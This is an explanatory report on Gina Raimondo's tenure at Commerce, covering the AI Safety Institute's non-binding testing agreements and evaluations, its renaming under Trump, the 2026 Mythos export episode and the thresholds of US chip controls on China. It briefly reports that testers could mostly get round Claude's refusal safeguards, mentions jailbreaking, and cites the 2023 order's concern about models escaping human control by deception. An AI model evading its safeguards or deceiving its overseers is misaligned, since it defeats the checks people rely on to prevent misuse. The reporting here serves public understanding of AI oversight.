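# Gina Raimondo on the US AI Safety Institute and chip export controls

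## Who is Gina Raimondo, and why did AI policy fall to the Commerce Department?

Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, was US Secretary of Commerce under President Joe Biden from March 2021 to January 2025. Her department set up the AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced AI models, and wrote the rules that limit sales of advanced computer chips to China. She had previously been Rhode Island's first female governor, and before that the state's treasurer and a venture capitalist. She studied economics at Harvard, then earned a doctorate from Oxford and a law degree from Yale, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Former Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Joins CFR as Distinguished Fellow*.

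In the Harvard Gazette's *When making positive change, sometimes you 'break things'* (2025), Raimondo says that as governor she cut taxes every year, raised the minimum wage, made community college free and got rid of 30 percent of the state's regulations. That is an unusual mix for a Democrat, and she has stayed close to it, remaining friendly to business and keen on public money for training.

The United States had no AI regulator when Raimondo took office, and it still has none. A president who wanted to act on AI without waiting for Congress had to use powers that departments already held, and Commerce held several of the useful ones.

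### NIST and BIS

The National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, is the country's measurement laboratory. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its staff work out how to measure things, such as how well a machine matches fingerprints, and help industry agree on technical standards. They cannot order a company to do anything. Tabassi, who then led NIST's work on trustworthy AI, called it a "non-regulatory agency" in testimony to Congress titled *Balancing Knowledge and Governance*. A 2020 law required NIST to write its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, but following the framework is voluntary.

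The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, meaning commercial goods that also have military or weapons uses, and can stop a sale. BIS decides whether an export needs a licence, which is the government's permission to send the good abroad, based on the item's technical characteristics, its destination, who will use it and for what. Most everyday products need no licence, but the International Trade Administration's *US Export Licenses* warns that even these can need one because of who is buying them or why.

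Before Raimondo's time, BIS used this power on China rather sparingly. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* puts US exports to China in 2020, the year before she arrived, at $124.6 billion, of which $22.6 billion were technologies on the government's control list. BIS required licences for $478 million of those, or 2.1 percent, and the rest went to China without anyone applying for one.

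BIS uses the Entity List to control exports by customer. It first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction programmes. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy. Anyone who wants to send a listed company, laboratory or person the goods named in its entry needs a licence, and the general exceptions to licensing mostly do not apply.

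The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), in a version updated in November 2025, says that US companies may still deal with a listed organisation, though with caution. The most common policy for licence applications is a "presumption of denial", which means officials will refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Commerce chairs a committee with the State, Defense and Energy departments, and that committee approves every addition to the list and every removal. As of that update, listing a company did not automatically cover its separately incorporated subsidiaries, although a subsidiary that acted as a front for its parent would probably be breaking the law.

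### The executive order of October 2023

On 30 October 2023 Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main AI policy of his presidency. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for both voluntary and compulsory measures.

The voluntary work went to NIST. Within 270 days it had to write a companion to its risk framework for generative AI (systems that produce content such as text and images) and start developing benchmarks for auditing AI capabilities, especially those that could cause harm in cybersecurity or biosecurity. It also had to write guidelines for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or misbehave.

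The compulsory work was a reporting scheme, and Commerce had 90 days to start it. It applied to developers of "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security. The order's examples were a model that helps a non-expert make a biological or chemical weapon, one that finds and exploits software flaws, and one that escapes human control by deception. Developers had to report:

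- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from attack;
- who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in effect the model itself) and how they secured them;
- how the model had done in red-team tests, and what the company had done about the results.

Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report that too, with its location and total power.

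The order also had to distinguish very large models from ordinary ones. Until Commerce set its own thresholds, a model counted as very large if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. Running at that maximum, a cluster would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real clusters run slower, so several weeks is more realistic. Both thresholds were aimed at roughly the same handful of companies.

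Another provision, closer to export control, required Commerce to propose rules under which American cloud companies would report foreign customers who rented computing power to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Controls on shipping chips don't stop foreign developers from renting chips that stay in the United States.

The legal basis for requiring reports from developers was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. Raimondo described the plan at Stanford's Hoover Institution in January 2024. *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests* relays Wired's account, in which she said companies would have to tell the government "every time they train a new large language model" and hand over the safety results for review. That was broader than the order, which did not cover smaller models. The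 law firm Akin Gump's summary of the same remarks, *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024), mentions only models that take a significant amount of computing power.

The job of collecting the reports went to BIS, an export office that has also long surveyed the defence industry. It ran a pilot survey of AI developers in 2024. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) announced a proposed permanent rule under which companies would report every quarter. (A frontier model is one that is among the most capable of its time.) By the order's first anniversary, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), developers had told the department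 about their red-team results, training plans and clusters. The department's announcement named no companies and gave no results, so outsiders can't easily judge how much the department learned.

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, along with dozens of other Biden orders and memoranda listed in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2026 includes some similar tasks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The 2026 order widens voluntary government oversight of advanced models but requires no licence or clearance before release.

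### The CHIPS Act

Raimondo's third tool was money. The CHIPS Act of 2022 provided about $52.7 billion for making chips in the United States and for research on them, and her department gave out the grants. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, an interview from after she left office, she calls herself the law's "architect" and says she had to build a team and award $40 billion to dozens of companies. (Congress wrote the law. What she goes on to describe is running it, which was plainly a large job in itself.)

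Permits were one of the harder parts. Raimondo told a Harvard audience in November 2026 that officials had warned her of a seven-year wait to break ground on a factory (The Harvard Crimson, *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively*, 2026). According to the article, she worked with senators of both parties to have chip production treated as a matter of national security, which got the projects past the environmental permits.

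She told Chalfant (2026), in *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants*, that the law "was really an AI industrial strategy". That may be partly hindsight, since Congress passed it a few months before ChatGPT came out. Still, advanced AI runs on advanced chips, and for two years she was both paying companies to make chips in the United States and deciding which ones they could sell to China.

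### RAISE US

Soon after leaving office, Raimondo joined the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, as a distinguished fellow working on competitiveness and AI and as co-chair of a task force on economic security. On 25 June 2026, she and Eric Holcomb, a Republican former governor of Indiana, launched RAISE US, a nonprofit that aims to help American workers get through the spread of AI without prolonged mass unemployment. She is its chief executive. When Chalfant asked whether she might still run for president in 2028, she said she was working on RAISE US full-time, without explicitly ruling out a run.

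The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026) describes a plan to run pilots in a few states and expand what works. The pilots are to cover incentives for companies to retrain staff and move them to new work, support for people between jobs, and training based on what employers are hiring for. The test of success is whether workers get good jobs and keep them. Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah signed up first. In Maryland, RAISE US is working with Governor Wes Moore on a paid year of service in fields such as healthcare and teaching, for people who would otherwise be looking for entry-level jobs.

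RAISE US began with more than $500 million. *One of the Democratic Party's brightest stars is co-founding a group* (2026), an Associated Press interview published by Fortune, lists among its anchor partners Amazon, Microsoft, Bank of America, the AI developer Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind the maker of ChatGPT. The advisory board ranges from the former Republican House Speaker Paul Ryan to Liz Shuler, head of the AFL-CIO union federation, and includes the economists David Autor, Erik Brynjolfsson and Raj Chetty. *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026) reports that Apple, AT&T, Google, Walmart and the Bezos family joined the backers in October, bringing commitments to more than $735 million toward a goal of $1 billion.

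Several of these donors build the technology whose effects the group exists to soften. There is a decent case that they ought to pay, and their donations don't by themselves discredit the group. But RAISE US does not disclose individual gifts, so outsiders can't tell what share of the money comes from AI companies or check whether the group treats them leniently.

### Her worry about jobs

In office, Raimondo talked about AI risk mostly in terms of national security. When BIS proposed its reporting rule in 2024, the dangers in the announcement were cyberattacks and weapons, and her own statement was about national defence. Since leaving office, she has talked far more about unemployment. This change came before RAISE US launched. The summary of *Gina Raimondo on How European Industry Is Getting Crushed*, an episode of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast recorded while she was at the Council, mentions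 her fear that AI will cause mass unemployment and destabilise democracy, though the wording is the programme's. At the RAISE US launch in June 2026, she told the Associated Press that the country faced "a certain level of unemployment that could destabilize our country and our democracy".

In the McKinsey interview, Raimondo predicts "10 to 15 percent unemployment", with social unrest and political violence, if AI keeps advancing at its current rate and nobody helps workers through the change. She gives no source for the figure. The Associated Press story cites a Boston Consulting Group estimate that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million US jobs in five years, which is about 15 percent of the labour force, so her range is not unreasonable. But that estimate is an upper bound, and a lost job adds to unemployment only until the person who held it finds another. At the Harvard event in November,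 someone asked how this fit with historically low unemployment. Holcomb replied that the statistics masked AI's effect, which may be true but is hard to test.

By then she had mostly given up on Washington. In June she told Chalfant that there was "a bit of time" before any large disruption, and that she was meeting the acting labour secretary, whose approach she liked. In November she told the Harvard audience she had "almost no confidence that the federal government will do anything until this massive crisis".

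That is in tension with her most striking remark to McKinsey. The interview is undated, but she mentions Trump's triple-digit tariffs, so it took place after April 2025. The interviewer, who had himself brought up mass unemployment and political upheaval, asked her to name AI's biggest risk and biggest opportunity and to say who was responsible for balancing them. She replied that everyone was, and that it was a problem for collective action: "No company will unilaterally slow down [AI development]" (McKinsey's brackets). She said government regulation, industry bodies and business leaders would therefore have to step in.

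In the same answer she calls herself an "AI enthusiast" and says she wants the United States to win, so it would be a stretch to read this as a call for a pause. Her forecast assumes that AI keeps its present pace and that workers get no help, and changing either would be enough to avoid the outcome she fears. RAISE US works on helping workers. Government regulation is the first remedy she names for the pace, but she no longer expects the federal government to act in time.

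## What dangers did she see in AI, and what was the AI Safety Institute meant to do?

Raimondo described the dangers she saw in AI on three main occasions: at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, during the Seoul summit in May 2024, and in San Francisco in November 2024. Her list of dangers grew over that year. The institute she set up to deal with them stayed small and never had the power to stop a company from releasing a model.

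### Bletchley Park, November 2023

Raimondo spoke at Britain's AI Safety Summit on 1 November, two days after Biden signed his executive order on AI. In her speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*, she named two dangers in the most advanced systems. People might misuse them, and the systems "may not operate as we intend", which is a problem even when users mean well. She gave no example of either danger and didn't say how likely they were.

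She proposed to address both dangers largely through testing. The United States would create an AI Safety Institute inside NIST to help develop standards and provide places to test models for known and emerging risks. Universities, companies and nonprofits would join a consortium to support it. Britain had just launched its own institute, and she promised a formal partnership between the two.

She ended by comparing AI to the nuclear age, when superpowers had cooperated on what she called "global mechanisms of assurance". AI was more complex, she said, because it involved all nations and the private sector. The private sector's role matters more than she suggested, because governments owned the nuclear weapons and could bind themselves by treaty, whereas companies were building the most advanced AI and NIST could not bind them to anything.

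In April 2024, Raimondo and the UK technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, signed a memorandum of understanding that made their countries' AI safety institutes partners. According to the British institute, AISI, the two agreed to test advanced models together, share research and access to models, and exchange experts. In *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo*, delivered at the signing, she said she expected more such partnerships to grow into a global network of government scientific bodies, because unsafe AI built in one country could endanger all the others.

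### Seoul, May 2024

Her department announced the plan for that network on 21 May 2024, as a second summit opened in Seoul. The announcement, *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, also introduced a strategy for the US institute. The strategy was based on the principles that beneficial AI depends on safety and that safety depends on science. Its three goals were to advance that science, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on them.

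This is all rather general, but the second principle reflected a choice about where to start. The problems the institute planned to work on included several gaps in measurement. Developers had no standard metrics for frontier models, and the methods for testing them were immature.

Raimondo announced the network through a written statement in a press release. There is no sign that she spoke at the Seoul summit, so TIME's later report that she announced the network there is only loosely true. The leaders met online on the day of the announcement, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Prime Minister Kishida's Participation in the AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session*, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that Vice President Kamala Harris represented the United States. Ministers met in person the next day.

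Besides her press release, the network was based on a statement of intent, signed by ten countries and the European Union, that their institutes would cooperate. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* credits the Korean and British hosts with securing the statement.

She gave an interview that week to NPR, the US public radio network. Tri States Public Radio published the transcript as *Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo says "Congress needs to act"* (2024). When the interviewer, Ari Shapiro, asked for a concrete example of the risks, she named misinformation, deepfakes and models that do things their developers did not know they could do. She said the government would be "testing all of the most sophisticated models before they're released". That was a large promise, since the institute's first testing agreements were still three months away and covered two companies.

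Shapiro also asked about China. Its government took part in the Seoul summit, though CSIS notes that the hosts invited it only to the ministers' meeting. China was not in the planned network. Raimondo said she was starting with "like-minded countries" but wanted as many as possible to join. She could imagine the United States and China agreeing on a common standard to keep AI out of bioterrorism, or one on AI and nuclear weapons.

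### San Francisco, November 2024

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, about two weeks after Trump won the presidential election. TIME lists its members as the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the European Commission. China was not a member. On the day Raimondo spoke, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a model that observers thought was the first to rival o1, OpenAI's model trained to reason before it answers.

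Her opening speech, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the Inaugural convening*, was much darker than the one at Bletchley. She argued that earlier technologies automated particular tasks, and the workers they displaced eventually found other jobs, but that AI might replace "the human mind" and leave workers with no other jobs to move to. She mentioned that some experts feared human extinction, but didn't say whether she agreed.

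She thought none of this was inevitable, because people were building the technology and could choose how. She compared AI with supply chains, which companies had organised purely for efficiency and profit. That made goods cheaper, but American workers lost their jobs and the chains became fragile. AI might do similar harm if left to the market. She therefore proposed two principles: do not release models that will endanger people, and make sure AI serves people "not the other way around".

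Most of the second principle was about work. She wanted better training and education throughout a career, AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, and development "at a pace that allows us to adjust". So she already feared mass unemployment while in office, as she does in her later interviews, though national security took up more of her time. She was hopeful too, and spent a good part of the speech on how AI could help with cancer drugs, overworked doctors and teachers' paperwork.

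Raimondo's spoken remarks were a little milder than the published text, which she had prepared beforehand. In the prepared text, she called developing AI as fast as possible without regard for the consequences "not the right or smart thing to do". On the day, according to TIME, she said that "advancing AI is the right thing to do", but that going as fast as possible without thinking isn't smart.

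In her prepared text, Raimondo says, "If we can't certify an AI system is safe, it shouldn't be released." This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, where she says that the institute is "not a regulator". Nobody in the US government was certifying frontier models, and the science for doing so didn't exist yet, as she more or less acknowledged. Taken literally, her rule would have kept every frontier model off the market, including one that her institute had just tested. It makes more sense as a statement of where she wanted policy to end up.

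### What the institute tested and found

On 29 August 2024 the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and would suggest safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that the agreements were not legally binding.

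The institute then evaluated two models jointly with its British counterpart. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes the first evaluation, and its *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the second. Each institute ran its own tests. Staff asked the model questions, gave it software tools and a task to finish, and had scientists watch it work. They ran the same tests on other recent models for comparison.

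| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice"-level cybersecurity tasks, share solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model (100% = the best humans managed) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks, share solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
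| UK: general reasoning tasks, share solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a large advance. The institutes found that o1 performed about as well as its rivals except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that no other model had. The version they received had trouble using tools, though, and might have done better with more work.

Only the US institute published results on biology. On multiple-choice research questions, Claude did about as well as other models and mostly scored well below human experts. When testers gave it specialist biology software, it improved and at times beat the experts. This is probably the most useful finding in either report, because testers would have missed it if they had tested the model alone.

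The institutes also tested whether people could get around the safeguards meant to make Claude refuse harmful requests, and found that they mostly could. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models, and that safeguards were only one of the ways a company could prevent misuse.

These numbers are rough. In November, the upgraded Claude scored 57 percent on the task of improving another AI model. It was also one of the comparison models in the December test of o1, where none of them scored above 49 percent on a task NIST described in the same words. A change in set-up might explain the drop, but a difference of eight points for the same model is about as large as most of the differences between models in the table. NIST called both sets of findings preliminary.

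Anthropic and OpenAI saw the findings before they released the models. The public saw them four weeks after Claude's release and about two weeks after o1's.

### Criticisms and replies

The most obvious complaint was that the institute could not force anyone to act. Raimondo did not dispute this when Shapiro raised it with her. "Ultimately, Congress needs to act," she said. Her department could work on the science and set standards, she explained, but fines or criminal penalties required a law. Geoffrey Cain of the Tech Integrity Project told The Washington Times that companies' voluntary pledges would not solve such a large problem. Some in the industry were open to more than voluntary pledges. At the San Francisco meeting, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, backed mandatory testing but warned that governments would have to be careful how they did it.

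Voluntary testing also depends on the cooperation of the companies being tested. Goldman (2026), in *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, quotes Gary McGraw of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, who worries about companies overseeing themselves and wants regulators to look inside the models. The Claude report is some evidence against the worst version of this worry, since the institutes published an unflattering result about a company that had given them access. But they had limited time with the model, and Anthropic was free to withhold the next one.

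The institute was short of money from the start. A 2024 spending bill included up to $10 million to set it up, and Congress approved up to $10 million again for 2026. That is about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The British institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* puts the American institute's current operating budget higher, at $15 million, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that it needs $84 million a year to do the work assigned to it in Trump's AI plan.

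Hardly anyone on the right or the left defends the low budget. The institute partly made up for it by using staff from other agencies. Specialists from the National Security Agency and three other federal bodies helped test o1, and in November 2024 the institute began chairing a taskforce with the defence, energy, homeland security and health departments.

Republicans had the opposite complaint, that Biden's AI policy was too heavy-handed. Goldman writes that Trump's advisers objected to safety efforts and licensing schemes they considered burdensome, and Axios reports that many Republicans and companies thought Biden had overreached by using the Defense Production Act on AI developers. Raimondo replied in San Francisco that safety "breeds trust, which speeds adoption and leads to more innovation", and that good testing made heavy regulation less likely. She offered no evidence for the first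 claim, though it is plausible. The Republican complaint has some merit when applied to the reporting rule, which was compulsory, but very little when applied to the institute, which companies worked with voluntarily.

### A new name and a new mission

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left soon after Trump took office and later joined Anthropic. On 3 June 2025 Raimondo's successor, Howard Lutnick, announced that he would turn the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) describes the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". CAISI would be industry's main contact in the government for testing and research. According to SSTI, the center's tasks include developing guidelines on the security of AI systems, helping with voluntary standards, and making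 voluntary agreements with developers.

The institute had already been doing much of this, but the emphasis had moved from safety in general towards security, and CAISI was also to look at foreign models. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, welcomed the focus and asked Congress to give CAISI enough resources and authority, a request much like those made under Biden. Testing also continued. According to Anthropic, CAISI and the British institute examined the safeguards on models such as Claude Opus 4 before release.

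The administration's attitude changed more sharply in April 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software flaws. Biden's executive order had listed that ability as a reason to require reports. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reports that CAISI had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models.

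Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, said the administration was considering a process in which AI models would come out only "after they've been proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Raimondo had said something quite similar in San Francisco about certifying models.

### The export restrictions of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted exports of Mythos and of Fable 5, a publicly available model derived from it. The department used the same kind of power that Raimondo had used on chips. According to *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* (Rinehart, 2026), this effectively restricted all access to the models. Axios traces the decision to a warning from Amazon about "jailbreaking", in which users trick a model into ignoring its safeguards.

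The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic has been vague about what it changed technically.

Rinehart thinks the department "strong-armed" the company and calls the result an ad hoc licensing regime, in which officials judge models by standards they devise in secret. The criticism has some merit, since OpenAI negotiated with the government before it released GPT-5.6 widely. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "very productive", and the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the release.

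Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. The institute had shown in 2024 that people could get round a leading model's safeguards, so a weakness in 2026 was little surprise. One source told Axios that a shared framework for judging severity might have avoided the export controls. Building one is the sort of work Raimondo had set up the institute to do. It is fair to blame the shortage of money and staff for some of the delay, but the science was also difficult, and a better-funded institute might not have finished in time either.

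### Where CAISI and the network stand

CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. The administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his appointment in April 2026. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

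In June the House science committee voted unanimously to make the centre permanent by writing it into law, with $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure.

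By late October the centre was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change follows Trump's campaign to rename AI "Super Intelligence", which Hendrix (2026) describes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's role is still to be industry's main point of contact.

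A more serious change concerns the centre's independence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politics or the AI industry could now shape the centre's findings. Others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money.

The same story says the centre has stopped publishing its research and Congress began asking why in August. The claim that it has stopped seems too strong, because NIST lists a draft guide from the centre on measuring how much AI helps people do harmful things, open for comment until February 2027, and an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that came out in mid-August. The centre may have stopped publishing only its reports on American models.

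Outside partners are still working with the centre. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, developed under a partnership with the centre. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the models answered most of the questions even when they had recognised the potential for harm.

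The international network also survives, but it too has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice for testing. That month the British institute published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, which they found was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

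## Which chip sales to China did she restrict, and how did she justify it?

Raimondo had far more power over chips than over AI models, because BIS could block a sale. In October 2022 and October 2023, it issued rules limiting which chips American companies could sell to China. In December 2024 it also restricted memory and more chipmaking equipment, and in January 2025, a week before she left office, it extended licensing to most of the world.

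### The October 2022 rule

The restricted chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies use to train AI models. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. Training a large model is too much work for one chip, so developers split it across thousands of chips, which have to keep passing results to each other. Training speed therefore depends on both how fast each chip calculates and how fast data moves between chips.

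The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set a threshold for each. A chip needed a licence for China only if it reached both:

- a computing score of 4,800, which is the chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on;
- a data-transfer rate of 600 gigabytes per second to and from other chips.

Officials would refuse most licence applications. The same rule restricted equipment for making advanced chips and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories produce them.

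BIS justified the restrictions on military and human rights grounds, saying China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. China also deliberately mixes its civilian and military research, so an exporter often can't tell what a buyer will do with a chip. That is a reason to restrict the chip itself, and not only sales to the particular customers on the Entity List.

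The chip limits took effect two weeks after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the rule, and BIS asked for comments only after releasing it. BIS answered them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). One commenter thought the rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations. Others wanted more time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts, which seems right.

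### How Nvidia got round it, and the October 2023 rule

Nvidia's A100 barely reached both thresholds. Nvidia lists its speed as 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 312 × 16 is 4,992. (Nvidia also advertises double that speed for calculations that can skip zeros, but that figure doesn't count under the rule.) The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the threshold.

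Nvidia then made the A800 for China. According to Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA A800 PCIe 4.0 GPUs*, it also performs 312 trillion operations a second, which gives it the same score of 4,992, but its link runs at 400 gigabytes a second. Chips needed a licence only if they reached both thresholds, so Nvidia could sell the A800 without one. It made the H800 as a similar substitute for its newer H100.

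BIS concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) therefore dropped the data-transfer test. It kept the computing score, now called total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

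The 2 is there because multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. For the A100 this gives 2 × 156 × 16, or 4,992 again.

The rule added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Only the parts that do the computing and use advanced transistors count towards the area. Without this measure, a buyer could have replaced one restricted chip with several small ones. A chip cut to a quarter of its size has a quarter of the total performance but the same density.

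A chip for data centres came under the new rule if it met any of these conditions:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 2,400 or more, with a density of at least 1.6;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a density of at least 3.2.

The rules were strictest for chips with a performance score of at least 4,800, or of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 5.92. Exporters could ship the other restricted chips to China if they notified BIS and officials raised no objection within 25 days. Chips for ordinary PCs and gaming were exempt if they scored below 4,800.

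Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met none of the conditions for restriction. Its speed is usually quoted as 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 2,368. A chip scoring below 2,400 is exempt if its density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is under 3.2. The H20's area is about 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 2.9.

| Chip | Total processing performance | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
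|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Restricted: over 4,800, with a 600 GB/s link | Restricted: over 4,800 |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Allowed: link only 400 GB/s | Restricted: over 4,800 |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | Allowed: under 4,800 | Allowed: under 2,400, density under 3.2 |

The second rule worked better than the first in that Nvidia had to weaken its chips more to comply. The A800, made for the first rule, had a third less link speed than the A100 but the same computing power. The H20, made for the second, has less than half the A100's performance score.

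Chinese companies had been getting around the rule by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres outside China, so BIS also required licences for sales to more countries and to companies with Chinese parents, wherever they were. Buyers in most of the added countries could expect approval unless their parent company was Chinese.

### What she asked of the chip companies

At the Reagan National Defense Forum in California on 2 December 2023, Raimondo said, "We cannot let China get these chips. Period" (Martin, 2023, *'We cannot let China get these chips'*). She acknowledged that some chip executives in the audience had been "a little cranky" with her about lost revenue, and told them that national security mattered more.

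By then Nvidia had designed the H20 and two other chips to fit the new rule. Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular threshold so that China could still use it for AI, she was "going to control it the very next day."

Her department was never that quick. The A800 was legal until the 2023 rule took effect, more than a year after the first rule, and the H20 stayed legal for the rest of her term. She partly blamed a lack of funding. BIS had a budget of $200 million, which she compared to the cost of a few fighter jets. Fierce Sensors' *Raimondo calls out Nvidia, others that sell AI chips to China* adds that about 100 BIS staff worked on semiconductors, while the number of permits and other tasks kept growing.

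More staff would probably not have been enough, because engineers can design around any published threshold. As Raimondo put it, "We just draw the line, and they engineer around the line." She wanted a continuous discussion in which the government explained that its purpose was to keep "AI special sauce" out of chips for China. Companies would then be expected to comply with that purpose as well as the numerical limits.

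That is a lot to ask of a company with shareholders. Numerical thresholds are meant to let exporters tell what is legal, and the H20 was legal. Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the company was following the government's "clear guidance" and working to offer compliant products. It's hard to see what Nvidia had done wrong, though Raimondo was right that the company had defeated much of the first rule's purpose.

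She also argued that the companies were overestimating what the controls would cost them. She said that if they were no longer selling to China in ten years, it would be because China was "designing you out". On this view, American companies would lose the market anyway, and the controls would at most make that happen sooner. She gave no figures to support this prediction.

### Was the goal military or AI itself?

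Later that month, Raimondo said Nvidia could still sell commercial AI chips to China, according to ExecutiveGov's *Gina Raimondo on Permissible Sale of Nvidia's AI Chips to China*, which relays a Reuters report. She ruled out the most powerful chips, "which would enable China to train their frontier models".

This annoyed people in the industry. According to The Wire China's *The Industry View of U.S. Export Controls*, confusion about the purpose of the controls "reached a crescendo" after Raimondo said in an interview that they aimed to stop China developing frontier models. Companies had thought the purpose was military. Frontier models can help design weapons, but most of their uses are civilian, such as writing software or answering customers.

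The complaint is partly fair. The 2022 rule mentioned AI, but as something China might use for military or repressive purposes. The October 2023 rule went further and named the training of frontier models as a danger because of what they could do in war. The goal had therefore changed, but BIS had published the change two months before her interview. She stated the new goal more plainly than the rule had, and left out the military reasoning.

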